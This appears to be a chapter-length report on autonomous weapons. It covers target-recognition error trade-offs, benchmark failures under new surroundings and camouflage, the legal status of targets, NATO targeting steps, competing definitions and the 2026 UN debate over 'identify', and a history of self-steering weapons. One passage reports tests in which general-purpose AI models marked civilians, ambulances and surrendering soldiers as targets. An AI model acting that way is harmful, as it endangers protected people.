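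That account is out of date. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage, has grown into a system that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In Ukraine, AI helps recognise and track targets, though CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes these as partial functions rather than full autonomy. The shortage of images has eased too. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on footage from the conflict. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone.

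### Missed targets and false alarms

Classifying objects by type involves the same trade-off between the two kinds of error, and its effect depends heavily on how rare the target is. Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. It correctly identifies 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. On average, this gives 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 false ones, so only about a third of the roughly 29 alarms are correct.

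In general, if *p* is the proportion of launchers among the vehicles, *d* the proportion of launchers that the software catches and *f* the proportion of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

proportion of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, 84 per cent of the same software's alarms would be correct, but if only one were, fewer than 5 per cent would be. A commander therefore cannot judge from a manufacturer's figures for *d* and *f* alone how far to rely on an alarm in a particular valley. Accuracy, the share of vehicles labelled correctly, is even less informative. It is 98 per cent for the software in the example, but would be 99 per cent for software that never raised an alarm.

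A stricter threshold might catch only 80 per cent of the launchers but wrongly flag just 0.2 per cent of the other vehicles. There would then be about ten alarms, of which eight would be right, and two launchers would be missed. Adding a second sensor can do better. If it had the same error rates as the original software and its mistakes were independent, 96 per cent of the vehicles flagged by both would be launchers. But if half of the false alarms came from lorries loaded with long pipes, which look like launch tubes to both sensors, fewer than half of the double alarms would be right. The benefit depends on the sensors not sharing a weakness, as it does with the three channels of a landing system.

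The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so no formula can determine it. On a warship in open sea, an undetected missile may sink the ship, while a false alarm may waste only some ammunition. On a road with civilian traffic, a false alarm may kill a lorry driver. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh these harms, possibly months before the software examines a particular vehicle.

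### Performance in 2025 and 2026

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition mainly on MSTAR, a public collection of images that the US military gathered of ten types of military vehicle in the 1990s. Modern networks score about 99 per cent on it. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from drone images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. When they divided the images at random between training and testing, the best of ten methods classified 96.4 per cent correctly. When they trained the methods on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and tested them on vehicles in a city, a factory area and woodland, the best score fell to 33.6 per cent.

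Changes in viewing angle reduced performance similarly. Networks trained only on images taken from 15 degrees above the horizontal did much worse on steeper views, and the best scored 21.3 per cent at 60 degrees. Switching to a different radar band made much less difference, and the best method still scored 89.2 per cent.

Random guessing among 40 types would give 2.5 per cent, so the networks had learned something useful even in the worst cases. The 96.4 per cent is probably inflated, because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates, and a random division splits them between the training and test sets.

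In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) investigated what the networks were relying on. He blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still classified the vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The ground in each image somehow indicated the vehicle type. The way the images were collected might explain this, but the details are not public.

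On the newer collection, Shaya's network scored 96.8 per cent in the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new ones. Blacking out the background raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been lowering the network's score, but the vehicle alone was still hard to recognise. Shaya also tested whether a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images would rely more on the vehicle, but it relied even more on the background.

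Camouflage also causes problems for ordinary cameras. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. They tested it on seven types of vehicle, mostly in close-up photographs taken from the ground. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that depends on both whether the label is right and how closely the box fits the vehicle. The vehicles generally remained visible under their camouflage, so the main difficulty was identifying each vehicle's type.

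| Test | Change in conditions | Score in similar conditions | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, radar, best method in each test | New surroundings | 96.4% | 33.6% |
| Shaya, radar, one network | New surroundings | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Stein and colleagues, photographs | Camouflage | 86.6 points | 56.8 points |

Stein and colleagues recovered part of the loss by using image-editing software to add artificial branches and netting to the training photographs. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 points without noticeably lowering it on uncamouflaged ones. Even crude black bars across the training images raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6. Developers can evidently prepare a detector for changes they foresee, but an opponent will look for others.

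Infrared cameras can detect some vehicles despite visual camouflage because engines, exhausts and tracks give off heat. But special coatings and heat management can reduce the contrast between a vehicle and its background, according to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (November 2026).

Decoys exploit recognition by reproducing a target's pattern without the target. *CCDNet* (2026) lists camouflage and distractors (other things that resemble a target) as major unresolved problems in finding small objects in infrared images. People fall for decoys too. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

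There is less evidence on weather, and it is older. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2011 review which found that recognition was reliable in good weather against plain backgrounds, but that false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against more complex backgrounds. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but this does not show that recognition from radar images is equally reliable in all weather. Liu and colleagues collected most of their images at night in light wind, without rain or snow, so their scores do not show how reliable recognition is in worse weather.

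These results do not measure how well any fielded weapon performs. Armed forces have secret image libraries, and they can combine several sensors or watch a vehicle for minutes instead of classifying one image. But operational conditions may be worse than those in a laboratory test. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that a model with acceptable benchmark scores may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs under pressure.

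The most worrying finding for a commander in these experiments is that the software can fail without warning. Shaya gave a network images of 30 vehicle types from the angle at which he would test it, but images of another ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. In the test, it correctly classified 69 per cent of the images of the 30 types but only 9 per cent of the images of the other ten. It mislabelled about 90 per cent of the images of those ten as one of the 30. An operator who saw mostly correct labels would have had little reason to distrust the rest. Since the angle of each image is known, Shaya suggests a simple safeguard in which the system compares it with the angles in its library and refers the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

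### Physical type and legal status

Even perfect recognition would establish only an object's physical type, while its legal status often depends on how people are using it. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the protection of civilians in war, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Physical type is almost enough to determine the status of a warship or a missile in flight, but it helps little with a truck, because the same model may carry shells for an army or flour for a bakery.

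The gap is even wider for people. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) stresses that image-recognition software does not understand meaning or context. Surrender is a good example. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one system that could recognise it at all, a Samsung sentry gun, since retired, that could detect raised arms. But a wounded soldier may be unable to raise his arms, others may wave a white cloth, and someone with his arms up may be climbing a wall. The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whether or not their arms are raised.

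Suppose a drone's camera shows a farmer with a rifle. Software may label both the man and the rifle correctly. But farmers in some war zones carry rifles to guard against thieves or wolves, and owning one does not make a civilian a lawful target. Unless he belongs to an armed force or group, he loses his protection from attack only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, for instance by shooting at soldiers.

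Sensors can supply relevant evidence. A track that runs from a farmhouse to a sheep pen every morning suggests that the man is a civilian, while a track that starts at a mortar position suggests that he is a fighter. Under the Protocol, attackers who are in doubt must treat him as a civilian, so software that simply picked the more likely label would not follow the rule. Designers could require a very high score before the software labelled anyone a fighter, but the score would still measure how closely he resembled the fighters in the training images, not whether he was fighting.

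An ambulance carrying fighters is harder to classify because the same image can fit opposite legal conclusions. If the fighters are wounded, the law protects both them and the vehicle, even if their rifles are on board. If they are healthy and riding to the front, the ambulance can lose its protection, though normally only after they have ignored a warning from the attacker. A camera might show armed men climbing in without showing who is hurt or where they are going.

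Software may not even register the ambulance's protected status. According to an article in Just Security, the red cross and the other protective emblems appear to be missing from the data used to train military models, or to be treated there as background noise. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models and found that they often marked civilians as targets in drone and satellite images. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that medical personnel, ambulances and surrendering soldiers were also marked as targets.

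The type of object is unusually easy to establish in the case of *a radar beside a hospital*, because a working military radar emits a signal that identifies it. Some loitering weapons, which circle an area until they find a target, already recognise radars this way. The radar is almost certainly a military objective. Software could also measure its distance from the hospital and estimate the reach of the blast. But proportionality also depends on the number of patients in the wards, which a camera outside cannot count, and on the value of destroying this radar tonight, which is determined by the commander's plans.

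*AI, international law, and the Minab test* explains that parties to a conflict have to keep civilians and civilian buildings away from military targets, so the defender may be partly to blame for the danger. The attacker still has its own duties towards the patients, even if the defender failed in this one.

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base, in a building that had once been part of the military complex. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Vision of Humanity cites a New York Times report that a preliminary investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. Accurate measurements of the walls and roof could have matched both the building's old use and its new one,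 so discovering the change required more recent evidence, such as images of the people going in and out.

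## Targeting: selecting a target and deciding to attack it

If outdated intelligence led to the strike on the school in Minab, the mistake was made well before anyone launched a missile. Armed forces often choose buildings and other fixed targets days or weeks ahead. Sensor data can show planners what is on the ground, but a decision to attack also requires a purpose and a judgement about how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

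### From a list of candidates to an order

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces the steps of targeting in NATO's published doctrine, which describes it as a long series of choices. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political leadership, first approves the broad sets of targets that planners may consider. Suppose one set is the enemy's rocket forces. If intelligence staff find a warehouse that seems to hold rockets, they describe its location, function and importance to the enemy, and add it to a list of candidate targets. Other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is. Reviewers then consider whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the force's instructions on when it may fight. If the warehouse passes, planners rank it against other targets, match it with a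 weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander approves the final list. Just before the attack, the crew has to confirm that the building in front of them is the one on the list.

When a rocket launcher turns up unexpectedly, there is no time for all this. Doctrine has a faster procedure, called dynamic targeting, in which people apply the same kinds of criteria in much less time and usually know less about the target.

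Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied the targeting process, argues that control over an attack is distributed across many people rather than held by whoever releases the weapon. For instance, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits. The pilot controls very little in those last seconds, but dozens of people may have worked on the target for weeks. This is a good reason not to equate human control with the act of releasing the weapon. It is less reassuring about a weapon that looks for its own targets, because nobody can examine a truck before the weapon finds it in the way that staff examined the building before approving the attack.

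According to Sari, software already performs tasks at every stage of the targeting process, but no existing system performs the whole process. Checking the quality of intelligence is harder to automate than finding possible targets, because it often means judging whether a source is credible.

### What the decision contains

Suppose the launcher in the valley has parked at the edge of a village. An attack on it needs a *military aim*. Destroying the launcher might protect a city within its range, or it might achieve nothing because the crew has run out of rockets. The aim also determines what the alternatives are. If attackers could gain a similar military advantage from several targets, Additional Protocol I requires them to select the one likely to endanger civilians least. If destroying an isolated bridge might keep the launcher from reaching its firing position, the commander has to consider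 the bridge, which software that only searched for launchers would never identify as an option.

The attackers also have to establish the *target's status*. The Protocol requires them to do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, applying the legal definition, and confirming that the object they are about to attack is the one the information is about. A crew can do the first three correctly and still fail at the last if the launcher has driven off and a delivery van has taken its place.

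The commander has to weigh expected civilian harm when choosing the weapon and timing, because each option puts different people at risk. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 95% | 3 |
| Small missile now | 75% | 0.5 |
| Small missile after the launcher leaves the village | 45% | 0.1 |

The chance in the last row is low because the aircraft has only a 60 per cent chance of finding the launcher again, and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Compared with the small missile, the large bomb adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success and 2.5 expected deaths. Software with good data on the blast and on who was at home could estimate every number in the table, but it could not derive from them whether the 20 points are worth the 2.5 deaths, because that depends on what the launcher would otherwise do. If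 the launcher is about to fire on the commander's troops, waiting may be very dangerous. If a ceasefire begins at midnight, even the small missile may cause harm out of proportion to what it achieves.

The decision to attack remains open after the weapon leaves the aircraft. The Protocol requires attackers to call off or pause a strike once it is clear that they are not aiming at a military objective, or that the harm they expect to civilians would be excessive. Suppose the missile takes 40 seconds to arrive and a bus stops beside the launcher after 25. A crew with live video and a working control link has 15 seconds to steer the missile into an empty field. A missile that guides itself by the launcher's shape would continue, because that shape has not changed.

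### Picking a ship and describing a ship

A naval officer who wants to sink a frigate can delegate the task in two ways. The officer can find a particular frigate on a satellite image and send a missile after it, leaving the missile's sensor to correct the aim. Or the officer can describe that class of frigate, mark out an area of sea and send a missile to attack any ship there that fits the description. The officer selects a particular ship only in the first case, because in the second the officer selects a type of ship and the missile finds one.

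Sari holds that a weapon sent to attack one preselected target does not select a target, however advanced its sensor, because it does not choose among candidates. A weapon sent to attack a type of target searches the area and compares what it finds with a description of that type, and a match serves as approval to attack. He thinks this arrangement deserves most of the legal attention. A machine that performed the whole targeting process would raise larger questions, but he considers it unrealistic for a deployed weapon, which cannot carry the computing power and intelligence sources of a headquarters.

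The same missile can drift from one arrangement to the other during its flight. Suppose that the chosen frigate can sail at speed *v* in any direction, that the missile searches everywhere the frigate could have reached after time *t*, and that other ships it cannot tell apart from the frigate are scattered at random with density *ρ*. The chance that the search area contains none of these other ships is

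exp(−*ρπv*²*t*²).

With five such ships per 1,000 square kilometres and a speed of 15 metres per second, the chance is 95 per cent after two minutes. After ten minutes, the search area covers about 250 square kilometres and the chance is 28 per cent. The officer still intends to attack one particular frigate, but the missile may well attack a ship the officer has never seen. Designers can prevent this by updating the frigate's position during the flight or by narrowing the missile's search area, although a narrower area increases the risk of missing the target.

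### Target profiles and critical functions

The description the officer gives the missile is a target profile. It might specify a length of 120 to 140 metres, a certain outline and radar emissions in a certain band. The *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2021) calls a profile a "generalized approximation of a type of target" and explains that the surroundings trigger the weapon when they match the profile. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

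A profile can be wrong about which objects belong to the type, and even a correct one omits most of what goes into deciding to attack. For example, a frigate that has surrendered matches the profile as well as one that is still fighting. The table compares what a person can consider in each arrangement, assuming the weapon has no link to its operator after launch.

| Part of the decision | A person picks this frigate | A person describes a class of frigate |
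|---|---|---|
| Military aim | The value of sinking this ship now | The value of sinking such ships in general |
| Status | Evidence about this ship | Evidence about the class, then a match |
| Civilian harm | What is near this ship | What is likely to be anywhere in the area |
| Weapon and timing | Chosen for this ship | Weapon chosen in advance, timing set by the match |
| Duty to cancel | New information before launch | New information about the area before launch |

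A link to the operator would help in both cases, provided that the operator had enough time and information to use it.

The Red Cross introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014 to distinguish functions such as selecting and attacking targets from those that weapons had long performed automatically. Switzerland likewise told the UN talks in 2018 that "what matters is the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously." In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), Hayir accepts this approach but finds the term vague because it doesn't specify what makes a function critical. She proposes judging whether a function is critical by its relevance to the law of war.

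Her test is sensible, but it makes the boundary less clear. Tracking would be critical whenever an unbroken track is the only evidence that the truck in view is the launcher someone identified earlier. Even navigation could qualify, because a bomb that flies to stored coordinates hits the wrong building if its estimate of its own position is off by 200 metres. Selection is still different because the machine's output helps determine which target is chosen, whereas a navigation error makes the weapon depart from a choice somebody already made.

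The Red Cross and Sari disagree about what this means for verification. As Sari reports it, the Red Cross holds that users must complete their legal assessment before they activate the weapon and may never delegate it to a machine. Sari replies that the duty concerns the particular object under attack, so nobody can complete it while that object is still unknown. He cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a commander of the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The appeals judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful based on the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case assessment of the targets.

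Sari's reading of the duty is persuasive, but it does not show that a machine can perform what remains of that duty. It could equally support limiting such weapons to cases where knowing a target's class is almost enough to decide whether to attack it, as with missiles in flight.

### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The department classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, a missile sent to attack any frigate of a class is autonomous, while one sent to attack a particular frigate is semi-autonomous.

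The Red Cross's definition is very similar. It covers weapons that, after activation, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The main difference is that the accompanying explanation emphasizes that the user does not know which object the weapon will strike, or when or where. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence or any particular level of sophistication.

Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and argue that, taken literally, it covers too much. It includes trained combat dogs and even soldiers, who also select and engage targets, and it would include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. It also leaves out a broken weapon, which cannot currently select anything. A state might therefore escape a rule because its weapon has a fault. The point about broken weapons is useful to anyone drafting a treaty. The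 chatbot is a weaker example, because the definitions begin with the words "weapon system", and Sari shows that military manuals generally reserve "weapon" for things meant to injure people or damage objects.

In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard give a more demanding definition. They require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. An internal state is whatever the machine currently stores, such as "searching" or "target at this position". The agent may also be able to change its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to another. Its users must deploy it to exert kinetic (physical) force against a person or object, and it must be able to identify, select *or* attack the target by itself.

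Lundgren and Wood raise several objections to this definition:

- "Agent" suggests something that can bear responsibility, which no existing machine can.
- "Kinetic force" leaves out jamming and cyberattacks.
- Because the definition depends on the purpose of deployment, an armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon on a reconnaissance flight, even if its operators could switch it to attack halfway through.
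- A weapon that rewrites its own rules could not pass the legal review that states must give new weapons, so the definition settles in advance that such weapons are unlawful.

The objection about deployment is the most damaging, since a regulator needs to know what a weapon is before someone uses it. The objection about legal review goes too far. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition allows the agent to change its transition rules but doesn't require it to. Changing an internal state is much more ordinary. A tracking computer does it every time it updates a truck's position, so the definition may be less demanding than its critics suppose. The word "or" also makes it broader in one respect, because a weapon could qualify even if the attack is the only step it carries out by itself.

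Lundgren and Wood's base definition keeps the standard view but fixes two problems with it. It covers only "machine-based" weapon systems, which excludes dogs and soldiers, and it classifies them by what they can do "if properly functioning", so broken ones still count. It also adds "identify" to "select" and "engage", a word diplomats had by then been discussing for much of two years.

### The dispute over "identify"

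States hold the Geneva talks in the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group agreed on a reference to autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target". Its chair from 2024, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated successive drafts of a fuller description. By May 2025 the draft described weapons that can "select and engage a target". He had dropped "identify" because he thought selecting a target normally includes identifying it.

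When the group met that September, a few delegations wanted the word restored. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, reports that the debate showed delegations meant different things by it. Some seemed to mean developing a target profile, while others meant recognising an object that matches one.

The difference could decide whether the description covered many weapons or almost none. In the frigate example, the officer writes the profile and the missile matches ships to it. If "identify" means matching, the missile identifies, selects and engages the target, so it is an autonomous weapon. If "identify" means writing the profile, the missile does not qualify, and neither does any other weapon that relies on a profile written by people. The Red Cross warned that this second reading would exclude many autonomous weapons.

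On the last day, the chair proposed a compromise using the Red Cross's wording. It restored "identify" but defined it as scanning the surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a predetermined profile. France objected that defining the word risked repeating the group's failed attempt to define "lethality", and said the description should stay broad. Several delegations said that describing a weapon does not prohibit it.

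The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, restored "identify" without the definition. It addressed the ambiguity in a separate sentence, which says that a weapon is not excluded from the description just because a person sets the parameters of its targets. That closed the loophole, but other delegations feared that the text now covered homing missiles already in lawful use. In March 2026 the chair added a second sentence excluding systems for which a person chooses the specific target.

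Delegations also disagreed about whether a weapon had to perform all the listed functions by itself. If it must, a state could keep a weapon outside the description by having someone approve every proposed target without really checking it. Sari takes this worry seriously but thinks replacing "and" with "or" in the list would not solve it. He would return to "select and engage", interpret selection broadly, and ask which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the weapon. This seems the better approach because it focuses on what people did rather than on the verb used to describe it.

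### Paragraph 25

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). States argued until the end over the description, which is in paragraph 25. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a set of suggestions from the chair that covers only this paragraph and is dated the first day of the final session.

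As Lundgren and Wood quote it from the report, the paragraph covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A sub-paragraph then distinguishes describing a type of target from choosing a specific one. In the June draft that Sari quotes, a weapon still fits the description even if a person has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

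The word "group" could have reopened the loophole, since "all frigates of this class" is a group in ordinary speech. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair said shortly before the report's adoption that he understood "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that itself determines which members of a class to attack remains within the description.

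An order to destroy the three launchers that an analyst found at a ford would therefore take the weapon outside paragraph 25, but an order to destroy any launcher in the valley would not. An order to destroy the launchers of a named enemy battalion is harder to classify. The battalion is a particular formation, but if its launchers have dispersed among identical ones from another unit, the weapon cannot tell them apart and will in practice attack members of a class. The chair's explanation suggests that paragraph 25 covers such a weapon, because the personnel have named a formation without determining which vehicles the weapon will strike.

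The chair also stressed the words "is capable of". He said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or intended purpose, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. Read literally, the description could cover a weapon with an automatic mode even while its crew operates it manually. Lundgren and Wood object that the reference to loss of life excludes very little, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. They are right, but this is a problem mainly for states that wanted "lethal" to narrow the description. The ICRC (2026), which wanted a broad description, had called the draft paragraph "workable and principled" in August and urged states not to weaken it.

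Türkiye accepted paragraph 25 as a description that leaves future understandings open. The chair likewise called it a working characterisation. The report covers prohibitions and human control in other paragraphs. A weapon that falls outside paragraph 25 must still comply with the law of war, including the duty to verify the particular target someone has picked.

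## Weapons that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen

Armed forces automated the aiming and steering of weapons long before diplomats began to argue over the word "identify". In most of these weapons, a person still chose the target. The weapons differed in how precisely the person chose it and how long the weapon then acted alone.

### Bombsights and flying bombs

Without air resistance, a bomb dropped from 6,100 metres would take about 35 seconds to fall. It would keep the aircraft's forward speed all the way down, so a bomber crossing the ground at 100 metres per second must release it about 3.5 km before the target. If the crew's estimate of that speed is wrong by 2 metres per second, the bomb lands 70 metres off.

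The Norden bombsight, which American bombers carried in the Second World War, was a mechanical computer for aiming bombs. The bombardier entered the height, airspeed and type of bomb, found the target through a telescope and turned knobs until the crosshairs stayed on it. The sight calculated the aircraft's speed over the ground from how fast the telescope had to swing to keep the target centred, and the wind from any sideways drift. It then worked out the heading and the release point. During the final run it steered the bomber through the autopilot and released the bombs automatically.

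The bombardier had therefore delegated the flying and the timing but not the choice of aiming point. He could still choose the wrong building, or lose sight of the right one in cloud and smoke. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets had landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Many bombardiers had stopped aiming by the end of the war, because commanders had most of a formation drop its bombs when the lead aircraft did. This gave the choice of aiming point to another person rather than to a machine.

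The German V-1, first launched against London in June 1944, carried no crew. Gyroscopes and a compass held its heading, a barometer held its height, and a small propeller on its nose turned a counter that measured the distance flown through the air. When the counter reached zero, the V-1 dived. Its launch crew had chosen the direction and distance, nominally aiming at Tower Bridge, and the V-1 had no sensor that could detect London.

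The V-1 also could not sense the wind. A 200 km flight at 180 metres per second took about 19 minutes, so an unforecast crosswind of 5 metres per second would carry the bomb more than 5 km sideways. The Germans had few ways to learn where the bombs were landing and relied partly on agents in Britain. British intelligence had turned these agents, who sent misleading reports meant to make the launch crews shorten the bombs' range. V-1s killed more than 6,000 people in Britain. A person had chosen the target in every case, but the target was a city, so human selection of a target can guarantee very little.

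### Torpedoes that followed a sound

In 1943 both sides began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of their targets. Aircraft dropped the American Mark 24 where a submarine had just dived. It had four underwater microphones around its body and turned towards the side where the noise was loudest. It sank its first U-boat that May. The German Zaunkönig, introduced in September, homed in on the propeller noise of the warships escorting a convoy.

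A U-boat captain picked an escort and fired in its direction. After running straight for about 400 metres, the torpedo began to home on propeller noise. It used feedback to steer, as an automatic landing system does, but it followed loudness instead of a radio beam. A radio beam leads to only one runway, but the torpedo could follow a different ship if one crossed its path and made more noise. It could also home on the submarine's own noise, so crews had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing. Allied escorts soon began towing noisemakers to draw the torpedoes away.

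U-boat crews that had dived could not see what their torpedoes hit. In the first convoy battle in which they used the Zaunkönig, they claimed to have sunk twelve escorts but had sunk three. Some of the explosions they heard came from torpedoes that had gone off without hitting a ship. The U-boat captain gave up both the steering and any view of the result, whereas a bombardier using the Norden sight watched the target until release.

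### The batteries of 1944

Like bombardiers, anti-aircraft gunners have to allow for an aircraft's speed, but for them the aircraft is the target. If a shell needs ten seconds to reach a V-1 flying at 180 metres per second, the gun has to point 1.8 km ahead of it. In *Between Human and Machine* (2002), the historian David Mindell describes how American engineers combined three devices to hit such targets. The SCR-584 radar followed an aircraft automatically once an operator had locked it on. An electrical computer called the M-9 director calculated where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived, and motors turned the guns to match. Each shell carried a proximity fuze, a tiny radio set that detonated the shell when the echo from the target showed it was close enough.

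People found the echo on the radar, ordered the guns to fire and loaded the shells. Machines tracked the target, predicted its path, aimed the guns and timed the explosion. In July 1944 the British moved their guns to the coast, where many of the batteries had the new equipment. The guns destroyed 17 per cent of the flying bombs that entered the coastal belt in the first week and 74 per cent in the last week of August. Automation does not explain all of the improvement, since the crews were also gaining practice and now had a clear field of fire over the sea.

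The V-1 was an ideal target for the director because it held its course and speed, as the director assumed, whereas a bomber pilot would have taken evasive action. Choosing targets was also unusually easy, because commanders kept their own fighters out of the belt, and nearly everything crossing it from the sea at that height and speed was a flying bomb. The airspace rule had therefore largely settled what a target was before the radar operator saw an echo. An Allied pilot who chased a V-1 into the belt risked being shot down, because neither the radar nor the fuze could tell his aircraft from the bomb.

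### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, extended this arrangement to all of North America. The US Air Force opened the first centre in 1958 to defend against Soviet bombers. Radars sent their data over telephone lines to computers, which combined the echoes into tracks and displayed them on screens. Operators pointed a light-sensitive "gun" at a track to call up information about it or to assign a fighter or missile to it. The computer then calculated the interception and could send steering commands directly to a fighter's autopilot.

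The "semi" in the name referred to the people who decided whether a track was hostile and what to send against it. They relied heavily on flight plans. An airliner far off its route or schedule appeared as an unknown, and they usually sent a fighter so that its pilot could take a look. SAGE also controlled the Bomarc, a long-range missile that it steered towards a bomber until the missile's own radar took over for the last few miles. The operator pointed at a track in the same way for either weapon, but only the fighter brought a second person close to the target before anyone fired.

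### Cruise missiles and stored coordinates

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies to a place its planners have chosen. The American Tomahawk, which US forces first used in combat in 1991, corrected the drift of its inertial navigation by measuring the height of the ground beneath it and comparing the profile with a stored map. Near the end of the flight it could also compare a camera image with a stored picture. Later versions added satellite navigation. The Tomahawk works on the same principle as the V-1, but it can measure its own position error, which reduced the typical miss from kilometres to metres.

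Better steering does not correct errors in the choice of target. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to propose a Yugoslav arms procurement office as the target but had got its location wrong. The bombs flew to the coordinates they were given, and a less accurate weapon might have missed the embassy. Cruise missiles have the same weakness because they also steer themselves to a target that people have chosen.

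### Locking on before and after launch

Vehicles and ships move, so coordinates alone are not enough to hit them. With an older wire-guided anti-tank missile such as the American TOW, the gunner keeps the sight on the tank until the missile arrives, which can take around 20 seconds at long range. The gunner is exposed throughout but can steer the missile away if the target turns out to be an ambulance. With a *fire-and-forget* missile such as the Javelin, the gunner frames the tank's heat image in a box, locks the missile's seeker (its homing sensor) onto it, fires and takes cover. The missile then follows the image on its own, so the gunner is much safer but cannot steer it away.

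The Javelin's gunner locks on *before launch* and can check that the seeker is tracking the right tank. Other missiles lock on *after launch*. They fly towards the target's expected position before the seeker starts searching. This gives them a longer reach, since the seeker doesn't have to detect the target at launch, but nobody has confirmed that the object it finds is the one the person meant.

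In the Falklands War, for example, self-steering missiles hit a different ship from the one the pilots had chosen. On 25 May 1982, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at a radar echo that they hoped was an aircraft carrier. By the usual British account, a warship's chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar, drew the missiles off that target, and their radars then guided them to the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*. The attack killed twelve men.

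### The semi-autonomous category

American policy classes both kinds of missile as semi-autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service gives fire-and-forget missiles as an example. Besides steering itself, the Department of Defense allows such a weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets already selected and time the shot. The operator must still decide which individual targets or specific groups of targets to engage. The Norden sight and the 1944 batteries would have been semi-autonomous by this standard.

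For missiles that lock on after launch, the department also requires crews to rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's field of search are the ones the operator selected. For example, crews might fire only when the last sighting is recent, or only when no other ship is near. The definition does not state how high the probability has to be. As the frigate example showed, the probability can fall steeply within minutes without any change to the missile. A weapon that easily meets the condition on an empty sea can therefore barely meet it outside a busy port.

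A crew may select a group as well as a single object. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considers the definition of a "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the current directive. He led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version and reports that the term had caused considerable confusion. It now covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

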